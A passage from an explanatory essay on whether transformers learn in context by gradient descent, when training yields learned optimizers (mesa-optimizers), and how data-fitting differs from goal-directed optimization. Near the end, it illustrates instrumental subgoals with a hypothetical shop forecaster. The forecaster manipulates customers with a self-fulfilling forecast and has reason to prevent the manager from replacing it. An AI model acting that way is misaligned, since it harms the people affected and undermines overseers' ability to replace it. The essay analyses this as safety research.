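| Cosine similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 | about 0 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | about 0 |

Identical changes would have a cosine similarity of 1, so 0.19 and 0.23 are low for two procedures that are supposed to be the same. Random changes are also a weak baseline. Most of them make a model worse, while prompting and finetuning both made it better, and two changes that improve performance on the same task may well be similar even if different procedures produced them. The high figures in the first row have a similar problem. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly when prompted, so it was bound to get most of the questions that finetuning had corrected.

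Dai and colleagues also list properties that prompting and finetuning share, but they designed the finetuning to have them. For example, both use the same examples in the same order and affect only attention keys and values. Even with these similarities, accuracy differed widely. On the same film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

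As further support, Dai and colleagues modified the attention layer by analogy with momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent in which each step carries over part of earlier steps. The change raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% in a model with 350 million weights. But it also gives recent tokens more influence, which they say is known to help language models, so that alone could explain the gain.

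### Tests on a pretrained model

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argued that researchers were confusing the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent with the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. Almost all the evidence was for the first claim, because it came from small transformers trained on solved problems rather than natural text.

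They tested the claim about ordinary training mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In one argument, they compared its weights with the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. At LLaMA's size, that construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference is weak evidence, because a change of coordinates inside a network can fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes.

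The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages their gradients, so their order can't affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, and its predictions varied far more than those of finetuned copies, even when the finetuning used variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent. The model could still use an approximate inner routine that is sensitive to order because each token can use only the tokens before it. The same restriction distorted repeated fitting steps in the 2023 experiments on number sequences.

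Shen and colleagues also finetuned LLaMA on the one, two, four or eight examples it would otherwise have seen in its prompt. They trained either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be. They then compared finetuning with prompting on accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the predictions less than switching from prompting to finetuning did. Prompting was also more accurate on most datasets. On the news task, finetuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

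Some of this gap may come from how they finetuned. They trained for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which they note makes overfitting more likely, while Dai and colleagues made a single pass. They also could not test every set of weights that might contain an inner model. They concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

Their results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a language model is like finetuning it. They are weaker evidence about a narrower possibility, that the model runs a small fitting routine on temporary quantities during the forward pass. Finetuning a stored value matrix is a different operation, so a mismatch with finetuning doesn't rule out such a routine.

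### Other explanations of in-context learning

Many prompts contain nothing like a line to fit. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model should answer "late". It already learned in training that "late" is the opposite of "early", so the examples only need to indicate that the task is to give opposites.

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, training on text teaches a model many possible tasks, and it treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task it faces:

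P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) · P(task | examples),

where the sum runs over all the tasks. Suppose that a model has learned three rules for numbers: add two, double, and square. The example 2 → 4 fits all three, so the model would have to rely on how common each rule was in training. A second example, 3 → 6, fits only doubling, and the model then answers 10 for the input 5. It has weighed rules that it already had and has not adjusted a slope.

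A 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues, which Rød and colleagues describe, fits this account well. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowered accuracy only modestly. A routine that learned the task by fitting the random labels should have done very badly. The examples apparently helped by showing the model what kinds of answers to give and in what format.

Bayesian inference and optimization can also describe the same computation. If the true weights and the noise in a regression problem both follow bell curves, the Bayesian prediction is exactly the one that ridge regression makes with the right penalty. Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformers made this prediction on noisy data. The Bayesian account specifies which answer a model should give, but not how its layers compute it.

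Induction heads are a more specific mechanism. They are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs", the head makes "Okafor" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads drive in-context learning, including when the patterns are abstract rather than word for word. A head that copies exact matches can't answer a regression prompt with a new input, but one that copies from similar inputs, in proportion to their similarity, is doing kernel smoothing, a statistical method whose arithmetic overlaps with that of a single gradient step.

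Todd and colleagues proposed that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. In the prompt about opposites, these heads would pass something like "give the opposite" to the final token, and the rest of the network would apply it to "early". According to Rød and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads across several language models in 2025. They found that learning from a few examples in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, and suggested that induction heads may be a step toward forming them during training.

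If that finding holds up, much of the in-context learning in language models may not involve a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because selecting a task already in the weights doesn't require a search through candidates scored by an objective. However, a function vector is only the heads' output, and many kinds of computation could produce it. For a prompt full of number pairs, it might contain a slope that earlier layers fitted.

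### Where the question stands

Prompts of that kind are the most promising place to look for an in-context optimizer in a language model, because Vacareanu and colleagues showed that some models do well on them and the answers can't all come from memory. There is little evidence about what happens inside the models, and it is informal. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, a set of unfinished research notes, tested Llama-3-8B on nonlinear regression with 25 examples per prompt. It reported that the model beat every standard method on about half of the prompts and performed much like nearest-neighbour averaging on the rest. The model's preference for particular answers changed sharply around layers 27 to 31, near the end of the network. That looks unlike the steady progress in the transformers that Fu and colleagues studied, but the model could still have computed its answer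 gradually and converted it into output tokens only at the end.

Recent work has not settled the question. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists in-context learning among phenomena that are hard to explain within a single framework. More comparisons of accuracy are unlikely to help much. Convincing evidence would be a quantity inside a pretrained model that moves towards the best-fitting line over successive layers and that, when changed, changes the model's answer accordingly.

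## When does training produce an in-context optimizer instead of memorized answers?

In most of the regression experiments so far, every training prompt followed a new random rule, so a network could not do well by storing rules. If the training data repeat a limited number of problems, a network can do well either by storing what it needs for each problem or by learning a procedure that works out the answer from the prompt. In 2019, before these experiments, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a simple model for predicting which one training will produce.

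### The 2019 model

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so ten bits can pick one option out of 1,024. Training can use its bits to tune the network's responses directly or to build a network that does its own search whenever it runs. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a search would add nothing. Chess has far too many positions for such rules, and in 2019 the best chess programs combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written search.

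Suppose that training has P bits to spend and that the environment consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let x be the number of bits of search that the network performs each time it runs, and let f(x) be what it costs training to produce such a network. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and training has to divide them among the N instances. The search needs no dividing, because the network applies all x bits to whichever instance it is facing. Each instance therefore gets

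(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this sum largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

The paper does not specify f. As an example, take P = 1000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search takes more of the budget to build than the one before. The best x is then N/2, up to a cap of √1000 (about 31.6), where building the search uses the whole budget.

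| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of the search, x² | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 31.6 (the cap) | 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With one instance, learning to search has little benefit. With 100, the best result comes from putting all of the training effort into learning to search, and each instance then gets about three times as much optimization as it would from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met.

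x rises smoothly because the number of training bits used by search grows quadratically. If every bit of search used up 20 bits of training instead, the best network would do no search below 20 instances and only search above 20. So the model is a reason to expect more search as N grows, but it doesn't settle whether the change will be gradual or sudden.

### Does the cost of search depend on the environment?

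The formula treats f as independent of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues justified this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever it is applied. Rohin Shah objected that this seemed plainly false. A practical optimizer needs to get a good deal of knowledge about its domain from training, or it will waste effort on options that training could already have ruled out. Shah also pointed out that many problems are hard in general but easy when they have a particular structure. For example, finding the longest path through a network of roads becomes easy if the roads are one-way and never form a loop.

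The authors agreed that f varies. They expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they require, and much less in how hard it is to build an optimizer of a given strength. Shah replied that his intuition was strongly the opposite, and the exchange on this point ended there. In their footnote, the authors now describe the difficulty of building the optimizer as only "relatively independent" of the environment.

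Suppose instead that the training effort needed to build a search grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f = N·x². The N then cancels, and the best x is 0.5 whether there are ten instances or a thousand. If the effort grows only with the square root of N, the best x is √N/2, which still rises with N. The argument therefore holds only if the effort grows more slowly than the number of instances.

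Regression easily meets this condition. The same least-squares routine fits any line, and its built-in knowledge (that the rule is linear and errors count by their squares) doesn't grow with the number of lines. The prompt also supplies the data for scoring candidate lines. Regression is therefore a favourable test, and success there would be weak evidence about environments where each new instance requires new knowledge.

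### Training on a fixed list of regression tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, in effect ran this test, though they did not design it as one. Each task was a vector of eight weights. They drew M such vectors at random (M corresponds to N), kept that list fixed, and trained a transformer only on tasks from the list. For every training prompt, they picked one of the M vectors and generated up to 16 pairs from it, with fresh inputs and fresh noise, so the network never saw the same prompt twice.

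They compared the network with two methods. The first is the best possible one for a known list of M tasks. It computes the squared error of each listed vector on the pairs in the prompt and takes a weighted average of the vectors, with weights proportional to

exp(−squared error / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. I will call it the memorizing estimator. The second method is ridge regression, which is the best possible one if the weight vector could be any draw from a bell curve.

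A case with one weight shows how they differ. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and 4, σ² is 0.25 (the value in the experiments), and the test input is 3.

| Pairs in the prompt | Correct answer | Memorizing estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), (2, 8), from a listed task | 12 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4), from a new task | 6 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

On the new task, the memorizing estimator gives the weight 1, which is wrong but fits much better than 4. Ridge regression is close but not exact both times, because its penalty shrinks every answer slightly towards zero.

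For any finite number M of training tasks, the memorizing estimator gives the lowest possible loss on those tasks. If training fully minimized the loss, a network would therefore learn this estimator.

When Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, which had eight layers, on up to about 64 tasks, it performed almost exactly like the memorizing estimator, very well on the tasks it was trained on and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its performance moved closer to that of ridge regression. They also tested it on new tasks halfway between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks failed there just as the memorizing estimator did. One trained on 1,024 did better than that estimator but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

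The shift in performance was gradual. To find a sharper threshold, they doubled and quadrupled the batch size, which gave the network more training prompts without adding any tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training made the network more specialized to those tasks, as expected. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks, even though specializing would have lowered its training loss. The threshold was the same when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size. A smaller network with four layers had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training for four times as long did not move it.

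The network did better than the memorizing estimator even when Raventós and colleagues blurred each vector on the estimator's list, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. They ran this test to check whether the network was still memorizing but couldn't store so many vectors precisely.

These results support the 2019 model's main claim that more instances favour a general procedure, but they don't show that a search begins at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues compared predictions and did not look at how the network made them. Several algorithms could produce predictions that match ridge regression, although the work of Akyürek and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues on similar networks makes a gradual fitting routine plausible. The memorizing estimator also scores candidates by squared error, so a network that carried out its formula literally would also be a small optimizer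 that searches a stored list. The threshold therefore separates stored solutions from general ones, but may not exactly separate networks without an optimizer from networks with one.

### How many tasks are enough

Using a larger network, Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold grew with the number of inputs. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for problems with 8, 16 and 32 inputs, or about 2,000 tasks per input. The space of possible weight vectors grows much faster, exponentially with the number of inputs, so the network evidently did not need training tasks close to every task it would later face.

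Theory for simpler networks gives the same linear rate. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single linear attention layer trained on a fixed list of tasks, in the limit of very many inputs. Even one layer can specialize to its training tasks, for instance by ignoring directions in which none of them has any weight. When the number of tasks and the prompt length both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, the layer shifts from memorizing to general in-context learning as the list gets longer. The paper reports the same scaling in experiments with full transformers.

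Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, asked how many tasks a single layer needs to learn the general method well. Their layer takes one gradient step on the prompt, and training only has to find the matrix that multiplies the gradient. With d inputs, this matrix has d² entries. After training on T tasks, seen once each, the layer's error exceeds the best achievable by at most about d²/T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The worst case is when the inputs vary equally in all directions. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, far fewer tasks are enough, because most entries of the matrix hardly affect the predictions.

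Newer papers find the same transition in other settings. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) tracks the loss during training. With few training tasks, the test loss rises while the training loss falls, and with many tasks both fall. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies tasks where the output is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Training on more tasks again narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones, but it also made one of the paper's two learners less accurate on the training tasks.

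### General solutions that fade

When the list of training tasks is of intermediate length, a network can learn a general method and later lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. At intermediate lengths, the networks first came to behave like ridge regression and then specialized to their training tasks, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. Panwar and colleagues had noticed the effect in 2024.

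Carroll and colleagues explain the shift from a general solution to a memorizing one as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that changes during training. The model learns the general solution first because it is simpler. The memorizing solution is more complex but fits the training data better, and with enough training it replaces the general solution.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a formula that makes numerical predictions. After t training steps on M tasks, they put the log-odds that a network will memorize at

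γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL(M) − ΔC(M).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's training loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex that solution is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data for each solution with standard compression programs, then raised the compressed sizes to a power β. They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to the behaviour of trained transformers. For regression, the fitted formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions.

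The network switches from generalizing to memorizing when the log-odds cross zero, which happens at

t* = (ΔC / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list of tasks raises ΔC, because there is more to store, and lowers ΔL, because a long list of random tasks resembles the full range of tasks more closely. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would make the general solution last four times as long. With enough tasks, the switch might not happen in any realistic amount of training.

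The 2019 model by Hubinger and colleagues shows a somewhat similar pattern. It takes P to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. With N = 100 and f(x) = x², training puts all of P into search until P reaches 2,500, and every bit after that goes into tuning for particular instances. However, the search in the model remains alongside the tuning, whereas the general solution in the experiments is replaced.

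Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute part of what Raventós and colleagues reported. In a simpler task, where the network predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn, they found a slow drift towards memorizing even with long lists. They argue that the threshold is the point where memorizing becomes too slow to show up in the experiment. Raventós and colleagues had argued that the learning process itself differs above and below the threshold. One of their reasons was that the time at which their small network came closest to ridge followed a steady trend up to 1,024 tasks and then departed from it.

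### A race and a limit on memory

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far on this dispute. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next symbol from the current symbol alone, so with the paper's ten symbols, each chain is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. A network can predict the next symbol by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and using its memorized table. It can also count which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works even for chains it wasn't trained on.

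Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind both strategies. The general one, which does the counting, is an induction head. The memorizing circuit averages information about neighbouring symbols over the whole sequence into a single vector, which a later layer uses to look up the right table. When the researchers inserted the vector from one sequence while the network processed another, the network predicted as if the second sequence came from the first one's chain. So this circuit does not go through the stored chains one at a time, which means a memorizing network need not contain a search.

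They found two thresholds, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found one. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized and never formed the induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, they formed it, generalized to new chains for a while, and then memorized. Above about 7,000, they should generalize indefinitely. The researchers extrapolated this upper threshold from how fast the period of generalization lengthened as the number of chains increased. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks memorized, was about 5,000.

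The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

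The upper threshold seems to depend on memory capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that looks up the tables lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since the effect of changing K could look like competition between circuits in one experiment and a shortage of capacity in another.

The race is a problem for the 2019 model, which assumes that training picks the best division between tuning and search. Near the lower threshold, what a network learns depends on speed. At 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into two groups, one of which formed the induction head early while the other never did. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised this possibility outside its formula. It noted that gradient descent can find an algorithm only if there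 is a path to it along which performance mostly improves, and that much of an optimizer may have to be in place before it is any use. The induction head has such a path because weak statistical regularities in the sequences push both attention layers in the right direction well before the circuit works.

Counting what came next is a general method, but it doesn't search through candidates. The experiment therefore shows only when training produces general solutions instead of memorized ones. A general solution that does search might be harder to learn.

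### What counts as a separate instance

The number of tasks in a training run depends on how we count them. Linear regression is one task if we sort tasks by subject. If we count each weight vector as a task, there are 32,768 in the list on which Raventós and colleagues' main network first matched ridge regression on new tasks. For the same training run, the 2019 model with P = 1000 and f(x) = x² puts the best x at 0.5 under the first count and at the cap under the second.

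In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues concede that their definition of N is "somewhat vague". For example, it isn't clear whether N is larger for an environment that always has the same broad features but random details, or for one with two kinds of instance that differ from each other but vary little within each kind. They suggest holding diversity fixed at every level except one and asking what happens as it changes there. Raventós and colleagues did essentially this when they fixed the format, the number of inputs and the noise and varied only the number of weight vectors. This works well in an experiment, but it doesn't tell us the N of a given set of training data. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide language models' training text into tasks.

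Their results indicate that N should count the different rules that a network needs, not the different inputs that it sees. The main training run used 128 million distinct prompts. With a list of 64 tasks, that comes to two million prompts per task, and the network still memorized. One stored weight vector handles every input that a task can present, so varying the inputs and noise within each task did not lead the network to learn to fit lines, whereas diversity across tasks did.

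By this count, a single job can have a very large N. A translator has to learn each document's terminology from the document itself, and there may be as many sets of terms as documents. This matters for the proposal to avoid learned optimizers by keeping each system's task narrow, because a task can be narrow in subject and still contain thousands of rules.

The spread of the rules also matters. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the region from which they drew the weight vectors for training. If the possible vectors are points on a globe, this region was a cap around the North Pole, and they tested the networks on tasks from around the South Pole. Networks trained on a small cap failed these tests, but they succeeded once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, or 30 degrees south of the equator.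 This threshold stayed about the same when the researchers changed the number of inputs. A small cap can contain any number of weight vectors, so training on many tasks isn't enough if they are all alike. The 2019 formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that every instance needs a completely distinct policy.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a case in which search has an advantage even with only one instance (N = 1). Suppose a network has to output a path through a maze, and training only ever uses a single maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn may take up more space than a program that finds a path through any maze. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce the general maze solver.

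This is consistent with the regression results, where networks trained on short lists of tasks memorized them. A regression task is a vector of eight numbers, which probably takes less space to store than a fitting routine, whereas the turns of a large maze take more space than a maze solver. There is also some evidence that pressure towards simplicity favors the general solution, as the maze example requires. When Raventós and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the network switched to the general solution at a lower number of tasks, though it also made larger errors.

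However, the shortest program is sometimes a fixed rule instead of a search. For example, keeping one hand on the wall solves many mazes without comparing any options. Searching also takes time, and Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long search may not fit into a forward pass even if its description is short.

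## What separates fitting data from pursuing a goal in the world?

A network trained on enough different regression tasks can learn to fit lines to new data in its prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and the safety researcher Lawrence Chan posted a summary of their paper. In December 2022, people on a forum for alignment researchers began arguing about whether such networks are the kind of optimizer that the 2019 warnings described.

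### The dispute of 2022

The researcher davidad complained that someone could read all of Chan's summary and miss the main finding, which was strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter disagreed, accepting that an optimization process runs inside these networks but arguing that power-seeking and instrumental subgoals depend on the function being optimized. If that function doesn't score outputs by their real-world consequences, the commenter argued, most of the discussion about dangerous optimizers doesn't apply.

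A third participant defended davidad's wording by quoting the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective but has no condition about consequences. They added that gradient descent would not count as an optimizer if only power-seeking planners did. The critic answered that gradient descent is an optimizer, but that most functions are safe to optimize, so a network that minimizes (x² − 2)² is not dangerous.

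The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to the claim for a different reason, arguing that the regression networks don't meet the 2019 definition because they don't explicitly represent an objective. The networks are like a program that computes one fixed formula, which happens to be the derivative of squared error, rather than a program that can compute the derivative of any function it is given. Nobody could therefore retarget them to a different kind of error.

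The arithmetic supports nostalgebraist here. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step on squared error gives the prediction

(η/n) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x_test),

while one step on absolute error, which adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, gives

(η/n) · Σ sign(yᵢ) · (xᵢ · x_test),

where sign(yᵢ) is 1 for positive outputs and −1 for negative ones. A linear attention layer computes its values by multiplying tokens by a matrix, and no matrix turns both 2 and 4 into 1. Retargeting the layer would therefore take extra machinery as well as different weights.

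Changing the objective can matter a good deal. Suppose someone types (1, 12) instead of (1, 2) in a prompt that also contains (2, 4) and (3, 6). Among lines through the origin, the one with the least squared error has a slope of about 2.7, because the mistake pulls it upwards. The one with the least absolute error has a slope of exactly 2.

nostalgebraist also argued that "optimizer" becomes vacuous if it doesn't require the ability to adapt to a new objective. For any program, one can invent a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does. A program that always prints 7 is a perfect optimizer of a score that awards one point for 7 and none for anything else. The essay *Defining optimization* calls these "trivial optimization targets" and doesn't consider them a serious challenge, though it expects a good definition to deal with them.

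Squared error is a nontrivial target because it wasn't invented after the fact to match the layer's behaviour. Statisticians used it long before anyone built a transformer. Describing the trained layer as a gradient step on squared error also correctly predicted how badly the layer would do on inputs larger than those in training, which nobody could have predicted from an objective invented afterwards.

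The charge is stronger against a single layer than against a deep network. A critical review, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, notes that the one-layer result is also "equivalent to one matrix multiplication". That is true once the examples are fixed, since the prediction is then some number times the test input. The layer computes that number from the examples, so it doesn't apply the same matrix to every prompt. But it applies a formula once and never improves on a guess. A stack of layers that each reduce the remaining error more plausibly counts as searching.

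nostalgebraist had no objection to the statement that the networks implement gradient descent on squared error, provided that nobody reads it as a general ability to do gradient descent, applied in this case to squared error. The distinction affects what the experiments can tell us about language models. If learning from a prompt includes working out what the objective is, a circuit with a fixed objective can't explain it. If the objective is always the same, the circuit might. A list of number pairs leaves no doubt about what to do, whereas "What is the capital of Germany?" could be followed by "Berlin" or by another quiz question, as the critical review points out. A least-squares routine cannot settle such doubts.

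Chan found it sensible to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, and he added nostalgebraist's objection to his summary, but he was still unsure how to apply the definition. He wondered whether a circuit would qualify if the prompt could switch it between gradient descent on absolute error, squared error and the single largest error, or if no prompt could switch it but changing one parameter inside the network could. He also wondered how much of a circuit we can change before we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one. He suspected there is no clear cutoff, as with most definitions in the field.

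We could treat retargetability as a matter of degree. Chan pointed to a paper on goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues, which counts a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to perform well compared with learning the task from scratch. By analogy, a circuit that fits data would be retargetable to the extent that switching its objective takes less training than building a new circuit. Someone could measure this in a small transformer.

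### Two problems side by side

The regression fitter solves

min over w of Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

with all of the xᵢ and yᵢ given in the prompt. A world-directed optimizer solves

max over a of E[U(s) | a].

Here a is an action or a plan, s is a state of the world that might follow, and U(s) measures how good that state is by the optimizer's own objective. E[U(s) | a] is the average of U over the states that might follow a, weighted by how likely each one is if the optimizer does a. To calculate this average, the optimizer needs a model of how its actions affect the world.

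| | In-context fitter | World-directed optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does it search? | Possible lines w | Possible actions or plans a |
| What does it score? | The error of each line on the pairs in the prompt | The states of the world that it expects each plan to lead to |
| Can its output change what it scores? | No, the pairs are fixed before the search starts | Yes, it chooses the output for its effect on those states |
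| How far ahead does it look? | It doesn't look ahead | As far as its objective and its model reach |
| Can someone retarget it? | Not in the networks above, which have squared error built in | Often, by replacing U and keeping the model and the search |

Unlike an optimizer with a goal about the world, the fitter has no model of what its output will do to anything outside the network. The mathematical form of the two problems doesn't separate them. Both involve finding the best member of a set, and we could write the fitter's problem in the other form by letting s be the slope it ends up with and U be minus the squared error.

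A chess program is an intermediate case. It chooses moves based on the positions they lead to, but its model covers only arrangements of pieces on a board.

Retargetability is also separate from being directed at the world. A general-purpose minimization program from a software library accepts any function a user gives it, so it is fully retargetable, but it has no model of the world. A heat-seeking missile affects the world a great deal, but its guidance may consist of fixed formulas that would be hard to adapt to another goal. The regression fitter is neither retargetable nor directed at the world, which made the two properties easy to confuse in the forum dispute.

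The two properties raise different safety concerns. Instrumental subgoals are useful to a system only if it selects outputs by their consequences. Retargetability affects what happens when training or deliberate intervention changes the system's objective. A retargetable planner with the wrong U would be dangerous because it would apply all its skill to the wrong goal, but developers could perhaps replace U if they could find it inside the network.

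### A forecaster for a shop

A shopkeeper wants to predict how many bags of flour the shop will sell next week. In recent weeks it sold 89 bags when it opened on four days, 100 on five days and 114 on six. The line through the origin with the least squared error has a slope of 1540/77 = 20 bags a day. The shop will open on five days next week, so a forecaster that fits the data, which we can call the fitting forecaster, reports 100. Real sales typically differ from its forecast by about 10 bags, for reasons nobody can predict.

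The shop has 160 bags of flour in stock and posts each forecast on its door. A forecast of up to 140 has no effect on customers. A higher forecast makes them worry that the flour will run out, and they hurry to buy it until all 160 bags are sold.

Unlike the fitting forecaster, a steering forecaster has a model of these reactions and chooses the forecast it expects to be most accurate. In the notation above, a is the forecast, s is next week's sales, and U is minus the squared difference between them. Posting 100 has an expected squared error of 10² = 100, while posting 160 has an expected squared error of zero, because the shop would sell out and its sales would be perfectly predictable. The steering forecaster therefore posts 160 and causes a run on flour.

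Both forecasters minimize squared error, so their loss function alone doesn't distinguish them. The fitting forecaster applies this loss to past sales, and the steering forecaster to future sales that its own forecast will help bring about.

They would also be hard to tell apart in a test. If the shop keeps the forecasts in a drawer, customers can't react to them, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is average sales, which is 100. Both forecasters would then predict 100 every week, and their forecasts would differ only after the shop started posting them.

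A good forecaster has to account for its own influence, because a forecast of 150 will be wrong if it causes a run. But in this shop there are two forecasts, 100 and 160, that would each turn out to be right, given the reactions it caused. Past sales alone support 100. To prefer 160, a system has to compare the futures that the two forecasts would produce and choose between them.

The steering forecaster is retargetable. If we replace U with minus the number of customers who find the shelves empty, the same model and search lead it to post 100, or any other figure that won't alarm people. If we replace U with the number of bags sold, it causes a run again.

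### Why instrumental subgoals follow in one case only

*Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a wiki with many articles on AI safety, gives an everyday example of choosing by consequences. People go to the airport so that they will later be in Oxford, not because they like airports. Someone who wants to be in Rome may go to the same airport. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* points out that, because very different goals can call for the same steps, people who came across a huge machine strung with superconducting cables could conclude that an advanced civilization had built it, even if they didn't know what it was for.

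Suppose the world could end up in any of ten states, and an optimizer's goal is to reach one of them. One opening move leaves two of the states within reach, and another leaves the other eight. The optimizer will choose the second move for eight of the ten possible goals. Gaining money or computing power, or staying in operation, tends to be like the second move because it keeps many later states within reach.

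The argument for instrumental subgoals holds only if the optimizer's objective depends on states that come some time after its first move, early moves affect which later states it can reach, and its search includes such moves and predicts their effects well enough. Instrumental subgoals therefore depend on how a system chooses among plans, as well as on the goals and plans themselves.

With a horizon of one week, the steering forecaster has little use for subgoals. Suppose instead that its score is the number of weeks in the coming year in which its forecast is exactly right. It benefits if customers trust its forecasts, since they might otherwise stop reacting to them. It also benefits if the shop keeps its stockroom small, because a smaller stock is easier to sell out. And it has a reason to prevent the manager from replacing it in March, since it can't make correct forecasts after that.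 If its goal were to sell as many bags as possible, it would still benefit from customers' trust and from the manager keeping it.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, not all, though, so the details of the objective matter. If the score were the total error over the year, with lower totals better, a forecaster that is switched off would make no errors, and the steering forecaster would have no reason to avoid replacement.

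The regression fitter can't have instrumental subgoals, because no line is useful as a means of reaching another. For the prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared error of the line y = wx is 5 for w = 1, 0 for w = 2 and 5 for w = 3. Trying w = 1 first doesn't change the error of w = 2 or make w = 2 easier to reach.

A fitter would also benefit from more computing power, since networks with more layers fit more accurately. But extra layers are not among the candidates that the fitter compares, and w = 2 has the same error however many layers there are. The deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues do take a preparatory step that helps with many regression problems, transforming the inputs to even out the steepness of the loss. But training built that step into the weights, and the network doesn't choose it by predicting that it will help.

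The same distinction between training and the trained network applies to systems that act in the world. Arbital's article on consequentialist cognition describes a program for the video game Pong that may just repeat whatever won in the past. Its moves are connected to winning because training kept the moves that won, but the program itself need not look ahead. If such a program had learned to gather resources, it would do so from something like habit and could not work out a new way to get them. Such a program is therefore not a world-directed optimizer, although its habits could still do harm.

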